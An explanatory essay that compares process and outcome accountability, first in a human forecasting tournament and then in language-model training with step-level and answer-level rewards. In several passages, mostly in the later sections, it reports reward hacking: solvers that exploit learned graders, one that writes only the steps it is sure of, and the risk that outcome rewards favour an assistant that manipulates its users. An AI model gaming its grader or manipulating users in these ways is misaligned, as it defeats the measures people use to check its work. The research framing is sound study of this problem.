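In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers and the task took one session. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens over a longer period when nobody knows the answers in advance. It uses a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence, from August 2014 to June 2015. The tournament had 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Forecasters gave a probability and a written explanation, and could update both until the question closed.

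The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to be judged on their process, their accuracy or both, with just over 600 in each group. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams. Everyone first took a 90-minute online course in the CHAMPS KNOW guidelines, so even those judged only on accuracy had learned the recommended method.

The first half of the guidelines covers reasoning. Forecasters should start from how often similar events have happened, search for information, adjust their forecasts as time passes, look for mathematical models, review past forecasts and put their effort where it is most likely to help. On the missile question, a forecaster might start from the number of such tests in recent years and then lower the estimate as June approached without one. The second half covers politics: what powerful people want and can do, which rules institutions follow, what pressure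 ordinary people might apply, and how much is unpredictable.

The process group received a monthly score from 0 to 100. Half of it came from four counts: forecasts per question, web links per explanation, clicks on news stories, and explanations the forecaster had marked as especially useful. The researchers chose these measures because they had correlated with accuracy in the tournament's first three years, but did not tell forecasters exactly what was being counted. For the other half, trained forecasters from outside the experiment rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on how useful they were and how insightfully they applied the guidelines. About 11 people rated each explanation without seeing the author's name or probability, so the rating did not depend on the forecast.

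The outcome group received accuracy scores as questions closed, about three times a month, and could see how they ranked. The combined group received both kinds of score, which counted equally. All three groups learned how their questions had turned out, so the process group also had outcome feedback. But it didn't receive an accuracy score, or have to answer for one, until the end of the season.

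### Brier scores

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. An option counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance that North Korea will test a missile, and so a 25% chance that it will not. If the test takes place, the score is:

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

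If there is no test, the score is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 2, and someone who always says 50% on questions with two options gets 0.5. The researchers scored each day's forecast and averaged the results, which rewards people for being right early.

The rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance is 75% expects an average score of 0.375 from saying so (0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125). Claiming to be certain, or saying 50%, would worsen it to 0.5. A single score is still partly luck, because even a perfectly judged forecast of 75% will score 1.125 a quarter of the time.

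### Better forecasts, less persuasive explanations

Chang and colleagues compared the groups by averaging each group's forecasts and scoring the average. They also recorded how often the outside raters changed their own forecasts after reading an explanation.

| Answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led to a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
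| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was more accurate than the process group (p < 0.001). On a question with two options, a score of 0.277 corresponds to giving the correct answer a 63% chance, and a score of 0.330 corresponds to giving it 59%.

Individual accuracy differed less between the groups than these averages suggest. The typical member of the process group scored only about 0.018 worse than the typical member of the outcome group, and on a second measure of accuracy the difference was not significant. This may mean that the process group thought more alike. The squared error of an average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, so when two groups have similarly accurate members, the group whose forecasts vary less can have a less accurate average. However, the figures for individuals and for averages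 come from different statistical models, and Chang and colleagues do not report how much the forecasts varied.

Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on the season's earliest questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. The researchers had expected process accountability to help at first, because the guidelines would protect people from common mistakes, but they found no early advantage.

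People may also have left the groups at different rates. About 85% of the outcome group stayed in the tournament, compared with 80% of the process group. This could have affected the comparison in either direction, depending on who left.

It is harder to say whether accountability of any kind improved the forecasts. Chang and colleagues compared a group with no accountability, which scored 0.411, with a similar group held accountable for outcomes, which scored 0.282. They acknowledge that the groups were not well matched. The first group also had no training and no feedback on its process or results, so accountability was only one of several differences. Their estimate that outcome accountability was about twice as effective as process accountability depends on this comparison.

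Process accountability did help people share what they knew. Readers were 29% more likely to change their forecasts after reading an explanation from the process group than after reading one from the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes made the forecast more accurate. But changes prompted by the process group's explanations didn't improve accuracy any more than changes prompted by other groups' explanations.

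The same raters had given the marks that made up half of the process score, so the process group had spent months writing for these readers. In that sense each group did best at what its score rewarded. The combined group was nearly as accurate as the outcome group and nearly as persuasive as the process group, which makes combined scoring the most attractive option for an organisation that needs both.

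### Learning from more results

Chang and colleagues think their result differs from the laboratory findings partly because forecasters had time to learn. In a single session, pressure to be accurate may only make people anxious. Over ten months, forecasters in the outcome group received scores about 30 times, close to the 33 decisions needed to tell a rule that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60%. That fits with the outcome group's lead appearing mainly on later questions.

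More results cannot be the whole explanation, because the process group saw its results too. It had less reason to act on them, since the researchers had promised that bad luck on a question would not lower anyone's process score. The promise was fair to people who had reasoned well, but it also made a result that pointed to a real mistake easier to ignore.

The experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues fit this account. All their participants could earn money for accuracy, so those who explained their estimates were in a similar position to the tournament's combined group. In both studies, having to explain their methods did people little harm as long as accuracy also counted.

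Outcome accountability does not always help, even when results are plentiful. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports studies in which accountability generally did not improve performance on very random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

### The quality of the guidelines

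A second explanation is that the guidelines were not good enough. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that most laboratory experiments left people guessing what their judge would consider good reasoning, so the safest response was to consider the problem from several sides. Real organisations usually tell people which procedures to follow, so the safest response is to follow them, even if they are poor. Sluga reports that outcome accountability produces better results when process accountability enforces a standard that does not suit the task. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, studied the trade-off between following rules too closely and straying too far from them.

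People held accountable for accuracy are freer to abandon a rule, which helps only if they can find a better one. Patil and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people accountable for accuracy were less likely to use a rule the experimenters had given them.

Chang and colleagues defend CHAMPS KNOW on the grounds that training in it had improved accuracy in earlier years. In their own data from this season, however, a group of outcome-accountable forecasters with no training scored 0.269, slightly better than the trained group's 0.277, though the difference was not significant. Training might still have helped individuals in ways that disappear when forecasts are averaged, but there is little sign here that the process group had much to gain by following the guidelines.

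In all three groups, forecasters who said they used the guidelines more often were more accurate. Careful forecasters may both use the guidelines more and forecast better, so rewarding people for using them might not improve accuracy. The same problem affects the counts in the process score. A curious person reads more news stories and forecasts better, but someone who clicks on more stories to raise a score may learn nothing from them.

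### Satisfying the judge

The third explanation is that people answering for their method try to satisfy whoever judges it. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability almost always affects how people make decisions, but not always for the better. When he asked people for their views on controversial issues, they leaned towards their audience's opinion if they knew it, and thought in a more complex way if they did not. Managers also tend to give generous performance ratings to staff they will have to face afterwards. *Do the Right Thing*, Brown's 1999 study of advertising managers, found that some who expected to answer for their predictions favoured information their superiors would accept over the most accurate information.

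The tournament gave forecasters an opportunity to do this, since an explanation could earn high marks for its research and its use of the guidelines even if the accompanying probability was wrong. The researchers had to discard a few comments that contained only text from a drop-down menu, and one person had written about 60% of these. Language models can also learn to exploit a program that scores their reasoning.

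There is no direct evidence that the process group forecast worse because it was writing for the raters. Its members may instead have spent time on explanations that they could have spent on forecasts. The outcome group's explanations were less persuasive, but this could be because its members made less effort either to please the raters or to explain their forecasts.

Process accountability may also have looked better in the laboratory partly because the people held to it felt better treated. Patil and colleagues suggest that interviewing people about their reasoning implies respect for their views, whereas people accountable for outcomes often received only a payment. Some of the laboratory findings may also be less reliable than they seem. One well-known result was that people accountable for their process put less money into a failing project, but Sluga notes that a later replication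 failed and that independent replications are rare in this field.

Chang and colleagues tested only one version of each system, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. They suggest that the process group might have done better with detailed advice on how to apply each guideline. The group received a monthly number and some examples of good explanations, which is more like the vague comments Johnson gave her outcome group than the specific ones she gave her process group.

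## Language models graded on each step of a maths solution

The raters in the forecasting tournament judged how useful an explanation was, and reasonable people could disagree about that. People can agree more easily on whether a step in school mathematics is valid, so AI researchers used school mathematics to compare process supervision with outcome supervision.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They worked at DeepMind with a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of its right answers that are flawed positives, meaning they come with at least one incorrect step. Human markers estimated trace error by reading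 200 right-answer solutions from each version of the model.

One problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model, trained only on answers, correctly calculated that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two, which gave the right answer of 12.

### Similar answers, sounder reasoning

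In the purest form of outcome supervision, the model attempted each training problem 96 times, and the researchers trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained it to reproduce, step by step, solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem, and the most common answer was used as its final answer.

The researchers also trained two kinds of reward model, which score solutions. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer will be right, while a process reward model, trained here on 9,856 human labels, predicts whether the steps so far are correct. Either can choose among the 96 solutions or supply the rewards for further training.

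| How the solver was trained | How it chose among solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then right answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
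| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then right answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, the final-answer errors are almost the same, but the model trained on right answers has nearly twice the trace error. Sampling error alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. The exact rates are much less certain, because the markers often disagreed. The trace errors are 7.9% and 4.8% if a mistake counts only when both markers saw it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one marker is enough.

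Outcome supervision required far less text, because an answer takes up a few tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and a written solution takes hundreds. This is a strong argument for outcome supervision if someone needs only the answer, but a pupil who wants to know how to solve the problem also needs valid steps.

Uesato and colleagues let the system decline the 30% of problems on which its reward model gave the lowest scores. This cut final-answer error about fivefold for the model trained on human solutions, but only threefold for the one trained on right answers. They suggest, but did not test, that a reward model can judge an answer more reliably when the steps leading to it make sense.

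### How a reward model learns about steps from answers

Training on an outcome reward model's scores gave a trace error of 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for training directly on right answers. Both methods used only answers as labels, so it is surprising that the first produced much sounder reasoning.

This seems to be because the outcome reward model had partly learned to recognise valid steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. If a five-step solution goes wrong at step four, the outcome label for all five steps is "wrong", while a human labels the first three "right". A reward model given only those three steps can't predict the mistake, so it tends to score them highly, as the human did. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a valid step was also easier for the model than working out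 the answer.

They warn that this may not happen outside mathematics. In mathematics, invalid steps seldom lead to the right answer. But an assistant that manipulates its users, for instance, may get better satisfaction ratings, and an outcome reward model would then learn to favour manipulation.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses a similar effect. A judging model thinks through a solution in writing, labels each step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on that prediction, but the training also makes the model better at checking steps.

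### Choosing the best of many solutions

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study at OpenAI, made process supervision much better known. It used a harder set of problems called MATH and far more human feedback, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Markers labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers used the labels only up to the first mistake.

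The resulting process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying these gives a score for the whole solution, which stands for the chance that every step is correct. Suppose the problem is to find the cost of fencing a garden that measures 6 metres by 3 metres, at $5 a metre. Three solutions each state the measurements, work out the length of the fence, and multiply by the price. They might get these scores:

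| Length of fence | Answer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 3 + 6 + 3 = 18 | $90 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 6 × 3 = 18 | $90 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 6 + 3 = 9 | $45 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The first solution is better. The second gets the right answer by the wrong method, because it calculates the garden's area, which happens to be the same number as its perimeter.

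Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring one. The process reward model selected a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The process reward model's advantage grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 problems from recent science and maths exams, it selected a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

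The main comparison between the two reward models is unfair, though, because they were trained on different solutions, and the effects of the differences are hard to separate. The process reward model was trained on labels from markers, who mostly saw wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had rated highly, since these were the most informative to label. The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random.

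Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model took the place of the human markers. They trained three small reward models on the same solutions. One learned from the large model's labels for each step, another from its single verdict on each whole solution, and the third from the answer key. The model trained on step labels did best. The model trained on whole-solution verdicts beat the one trained on the answer key, probably because the large model had rejected some solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

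OpenAI used the step labels to train only the model that ranked the solutions, although its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), said the company had trained a model by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". The model that wrote the solutions stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tested how well each kind of supervision selects answers, not how it affects the model that writes them. The researchers marked the chosen solutions by their final answers, so some of the 78.2% counted as correct may have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

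OpenAI argued that process supervision also has a safety benefit, because it trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

### Human markers and their mistakes

Human labels are expensive, and people make mistakes even when labelling simple arithmetic problems. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their labels because a marker often disagreed with others or the problem was ambiguous. The labels are also specific to the model whose solutions the markers read. Lightman's markers read solutions from a version of GPT-4, and other models may make different mistakes.

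### Labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the markers with a calculation. To label a step, they took the solution up to that point and had a model finish it several times, usually eight. They then compared the answers with the key:

soft label = continuations that reach the right answer ÷ all continuations

hard label = 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

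With four continuations, the hard labels matched human judgement on 86% of 160 steps from GSM8K.

This method gives every step its own label, as process supervision does, but it derives the label entirely from outcomes, without examining the step itself. In the solution that multiplies 6 by 3 to find the length of the fence, any competent model will go on to multiply 18 by $5, so all eight continuations will reach $90 and the invalid step will get a perfect label.

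Continuations are a form of outcome feedback, but they provide more information than a single final answer because they help locate the error. If seven of eight continuations from step two succeed and none from step three do, the error is probably in step three.

Hard labels also mark invalid steps as good more often as the number of continuations grows. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of recovering from an invalid step, either by noticing the mistake or by making another that cancels it. The chance that at least one continuation succeeds is then 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. *Math-Shepherd* reported that accuracy fell beyond four continuations and attributed the drop to false positives. Valid steps can also be marked as bad. If a valid step leads to a part of the problem that the model can finish only 20% of the time, all eight continuations will fail 17% of the time.

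### Why the labels looked better than they were

*Math-Shepherd* reported that a reward model trained on its automatic labels beat one trained on Lightman's human labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that this depends on the test. They trained the same type of model on labels from people, from continuations and from a judging model, a language model that reads each step and labels it correct or incorrect.

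| Source of labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of 8 | Score for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |

The score in the last column combines how well a model finds the first wrong step in a faulty solution and how well it accepts a sound one. Human labels gave the highest score on this test but the lowest at picking right answers. The differences there were small, and a simple majority vote (66.2%) beat all three.

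The order reverses because scoring reward models on picking right answers favours those that tolerate bad reasoning. A reward model that chooses the area-based solution to the fencing problem gets full credit, while one that correctly rejects it may end up with a wrong answer. Right answers with faulty reasoning are common on difficult problems. *ProcessBench* (2024), the error-finding benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, includes solutions from many models of its time. Human experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems.

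The benchmark contains 521 of these flawed positives. A reward model trained on the human labels found the faulty step in about 174 of them, while the same base model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found it in about 19, based on the percentages that Zhang and colleagues report.

Some of the advantage of human labels may come from the benchmark, because people also decided which of its steps were faulty. The human labels also covered different solutions from the other two sets of labels. The comparison between labels from the judging model and labels from continuations is better controlled, because both sets cover the same 860,000 solutions.

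### Judging models and software

Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods by keeping only the solutions where the judging model and the continuations gave the same position for the first mistake, which was about 40% of them. Training on these gave roughly the same score for finding errors as training on the full set with the judging model's labels. A larger reward model built this way scored 78.3, but o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model with no special training for the task, scored 87.9. A model may therefore not need to be a dedicated process reward model to judge steps well.

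Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a judge who reads forwards often flags the step where a mistake becomes visible rather than the step where it was made. If step two wrongly assumes that a number is even, the judge may notice nothing until a contradiction appears in step five, and then penalise that step instead. Their method also checks whether each step can support the one after it, then looks back for the most likely origin of the mistake. It located errors better than standard methods did.

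Another remedy, described in *ScalePRM* (2025), is to have a model check each solution 16 times and use the agreement between the checks to select one, without an answer key. This should remove occasional mistakes, but not those the model makes every time.

Software can check some claims exactly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts process reward models, which are trained and can be fooled, with programs that test whether a step meets a stated rule. Such programs can't check every step. A calculator can confirm that 18 × 5 = 90 and that 6 × 3 = 18, but not that the problem calls for the length of a fence. Translating the whole argument into a formal language would expose the error, provided the translation is faithful to the problem.

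### Training the solver on its steps

Most large-scale training of reasoning models has rewarded final answers, but smaller experiments have used step rewards to train the solver itself. *Math-Shepherd* trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with either an outcome reward model or a process reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 81.8% with the outcome reward model and to 84.1% with the process reward model. On MATH, it rose from 28.6% to 31.3% and 33.0%, respectively. The step labels came from continuations, so these results are evidence that knowing where a solution went wrong helps, but they provide little evidence about the value of checking the reasoning.

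In July 2026, Palandye, Glick and Kaul compared process and outcome rewards on a very small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. Their process reward was the proportion of steps whose calculations matched those in the GSM8K reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They also tried three mixtures of the two rewards, and rated the reasoning of some of the models on 45 problems.

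| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 27 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 18 |

Rewarding steps produced the most correct answers but the fewest valid reasoning traces. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that process rewards made steps more valid, but their detailed results suggest the opposite. The model rewarded only for steps wrote long, repetitive solutions and often contradicted itself.

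The reward may explain this. A solution with two matching steps out of three scores 0.67, and repeating a matching step raises the score to 0.75 if the program accepts the repeat. The program also checked each calculation separately, so two steps could contradict each other and both earn credit. It did not check the reasoning behind a matching number, and a valid method that differed from the reference would lose marks. Johnson's trainees on the shuttle arm similarly broke fewer rules without grappling more payloads, but here the answers did improve. This may be partly because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally gives the answer, so the "steps only" reward included some outcome feedback.

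Palandye and colleagues trained each version once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. The model with a 10% weight on steps did worse than the one with no weight on steps. Either a small amount of process reward is harmful, or runs differ by several points by chance. The difference between 10 and 18 valid traces could also be chance (p is about 0.11), but the difference between 10 and 27 is too large for that.

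### Using step and answer rewards together

Putting a small weight on the answer seems to have greatly improved that small model's reasoning, with little loss of accuracy. Other researchers have combined the two signals in more elaborate ways, partly to stop solvers from exploiting their graders. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a solver trained directly on a process reward model's scores can learn to exploit that model's quirks without reasoning any better, which is a form of reward hacking.

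The *VeriGate* method uses step scores only when final answers give the model nothing to learn from. This can happen with GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt gets the answer wrong, they all earn the same reward, and GRPO has no basis for preferring one over another. With step scores, a nearly correct attempt can still count for more than one that is badly wrong.

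*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes Posterior GRPO, a method for programming tasks that rewards good reasoning only when the finished program is correct. A persuasive explanation of a broken program gets no reward, which removes one incentive to please the grader. However, sound reasoning also gets no reward if the program fails on a final detail.

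Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine the signals inside the reward model. Lightman's product can only fall from one step to the next, so a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it keeps a low score. Gan and colleagues instead estimate two probabilities for each step, that it breaks valid reasoning and that it repairs invalid reasoning:

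chance valid now = chance valid before × (1 − break) + chance invalid before × repair

Suppose the reasoning so far has a 90% chance of being valid, and the next step has a 0.5 probability of breaking valid reasoning and a 0.2 probability of repairing invalid reasoning. The chance that the reasoning is valid falls to 47%. If the solver then goes back to fix the mistake, in a step with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, the chance rises to 87%.

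Step labels directly train the estimate after each step. A final answer directly trains only the last estimate, but that estimate depends on all the earlier ones, so the training adjusts them too. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of Lightman's labelled data and three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. They report average improvements over Zhang's reward model of 5.6% when searching for solutions and 2.1% when training a solver. Their reward model started from a newer language model, which may account for some of the improvement.

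Flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer despite an uncorrected mistake, are a particular danger for this method. Lightman's labels stop at the first mistake, so the reward model has to learn most of what it knows about repairs from final answers. Because a flawed positive has the right final answer, its outcome label teaches the reward model that the mistake was repaired. Gan and colleagues tried to limit this by using outcome data that a judging model had already filtered, so the quality of their step scores still depends partly on how well that model assesses the reasoning.

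## Language models rewarded only for the final answer

Developers of reasoning models have relied mainly on outcome supervision, because step labels are expensive and a solver can learn to exploit the model that produces them. Comparing a final answer with a key takes little work and is harder to exploit. The best-documented example of this approach is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

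### Training on answers alone

DeepSeek began with an experimental version called R1-Zero. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that had only learned to predict text, skipping the usual stage of training on worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To measure accuracy, a program checked the model's answer to a maths problem against the key, or ran its code on a set of tests. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two markers, but neither reward depended on whether that reasoning was valid.

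This approach limits which problems can be used for training. DeepSeek's training data for R1 included 26,000 maths questions but no proofs, because it is difficult to check whether a proof is correct. It also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, and a random guess at a question with four options earns full marks a quarter of the time.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from many attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts. The reasoning traces grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not rewarded these words, so the model probably used them more because checking its work led to more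 right answers. But neither the word counts nor the AIME scores, which depend only on final answers, measure whether the checks were sound.

The traces were also hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples and later added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. This reward applied to the form of the reasoning, not its validity, and slightly lowered performance in a separate test. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give results for each stage in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in Nature. Training on the readable examples cut the AIME score to 59.0%, more reinforcement learning brought it back up to 74.0%, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. They conclude that hard problems, a reliable way to check answers and enough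 computing power are essential, and that large-scale human annotation is not.

Small models gained less from rewards for the final answer alone. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards for over 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME. The same base model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it to reproduce R1's solutions. Copying solutions step by step is a form of process supervision, as in DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems. But DeepSeek had selected R1's reasoning examples mainly for their right answers, so some of the solutions the small model copied may have reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

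### GRPO step by step

DeepSeek used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem.
2. A program gives each solution a reward.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an "advantage", which measures how far it is above or below the group's average: advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.
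4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in a solution more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.
5. Two limits keep the changes small. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of 16 solutions are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87. A rare success therefore has a large effect on the model, even if it was a lucky guess.

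If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, all 16 attempts fail 44% of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from them. *VeriGate* reports that, before training, a 7-billion-parameter model produced no right answers on 42% of the problems in the MATH set and 79% of those in a harder set. One pass through the training data reduced these figures by only about two percentage points.

Step 4 allows flawed positives to do damage, because every token in a solution has the same advantage, whether or not the reasoning step it belongs to is valid. Over many attempts, a step that usually leads to wrong answers will become rarer, because it appears mostly in solutions with negative advantages, but a bad step that usually doesn't make the final answer wrong will not become rarer.

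### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which are trained to grade individual steps, and gives three reasons for dropping them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Finally, DeepSeek thinks that a solver will inevitably exploit a learned grader, and that retraining the grader to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek found these models good at ranking finished solutions, but not worth the extra computing power in large-scale training. It adds that its failure does not prove the approach cannot work.

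DeepSeek supports the point about exploitation with results from a different kind of grader, a model trained to predict which final response people would find more helpful. During training, the reward from this grader rose while the solver's performance on competitive programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage. This is a good reason to distrust learned graders in general, but it does not show that using them to grade reasoning steps is riskier than using them to grade outcomes.

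Other researchers have seen solvers exploit step graders. When the *VeriGate* researchers trained a solver on a process reward model's combined scores, the scores rose but the solver's accuracy stayed flat. The grader's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH but much less well on harder problems, where many correct solutions received low scores. Final answers also gave the solver the least to learn from on those harder problems.

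In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a solver for the proportion of its steps that came before the first detected error. The solver learned to exploit the grader by writing down only the steps it was very likely to get right. A grader that checks only written steps cannot penalize missing ones. The solver's accuracy improved faster than usual at first, then stalled.

Most published work since R1 has kept the final answer as the main reward. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who thought R1 might have inspired almost all the reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025. In May 2026, *VeriGate* still called training on checkable answers a core driver of progress in reasoning models. Newer published methods, including *VeriGate*, often add a grader of reasoning but limit when or how its grades count.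 Companies disclose less about their newest commercial models, so it is hard to know how much they use feedback on reasoning steps.

### When outcomes are enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes can be statistically no harder than learning from rewards for each step, meaning that the amount of data required differs by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

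If an outcome is the sum of the rewards for each step, a learner can work out the value of the steps from many outcomes. Similarly, a shopper who sees only the total on each receipt can work out the price of every item, given enough receipts for different baskets.

The theorem requires the learner's fixed set of past attempts to include the situations and choices that a better strategy would involve. More precisely, no strategy under consideration may make a given choice in a given situation more than C times as often as the past attempts did. If C is 10 and a good strategy uses some step in 20% of attempts, at least 2% of the past attempts must contain that step. The set of possible explanations the learner considers must also include the true one.

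Jia and colleagues' main technical result is that, to learn from outcomes, the data need to cover only the individual steps, not whole sequences of them. Covering whole sequences would be impractical, since twenty steps with two options each make about a million sequences but only 40 combinations of a step and an option. They conclude that process supervision's advantage in experiments probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcomes.

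They also show that an outcome-based measure, how much a step changes the chance of eventual success, can serve as an ideal process reward. Researchers can estimate this change by sampling continuations from just before and just after the step. If 40% of the continuations from before the step succeed and 70% of those from after it do, the step is worth 0.3.

None of this guarantees valid reasoning. The theorem is about maximizing reward, and it assumes that the rewards for the steps add up to the reward for the outcome. That assumption fails for a flawed positive, because the outcome earns full reward even though one of the steps deserves none.

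### Long chains of steps

Later work has found limits to this result. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) calculates more exactly how much less efficient outcome supervision is than step-by-step supervision, and finds a gap of one extra factor of the number of steps. But it also proves that the gap can become exponential when an outcome counts as a success only if every step is right.

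Someone guessing the correct up-or-down settings of 20 switches has about a one in a million chance on each guess if told only whether the whole combination is right. If told which switches are right, they know the combination after one attempt. A proof is similar because one invalid step makes the whole proof invalid.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) describes the problem as a fading signal. If each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad early step, the outcome carries less information about the early step as more steps follow. One example is a factory that makes computer chips in 50 stages and tests only the finished product. If each stage preserves 85% of the signal, tests on 10,000 wafers can reveal the quality of work at most about 47 stages back. Under the same assumptions, reaching back 50 stages would take roughly 17,000 wafers, and 100 stages about 57 million.

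Sampling more solutions to the same problem, as GRPO does, helps only a little. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of solutions is worth no more than five independent ones. Emadi says that Jia and colleagues' theorem does not apply here because C grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

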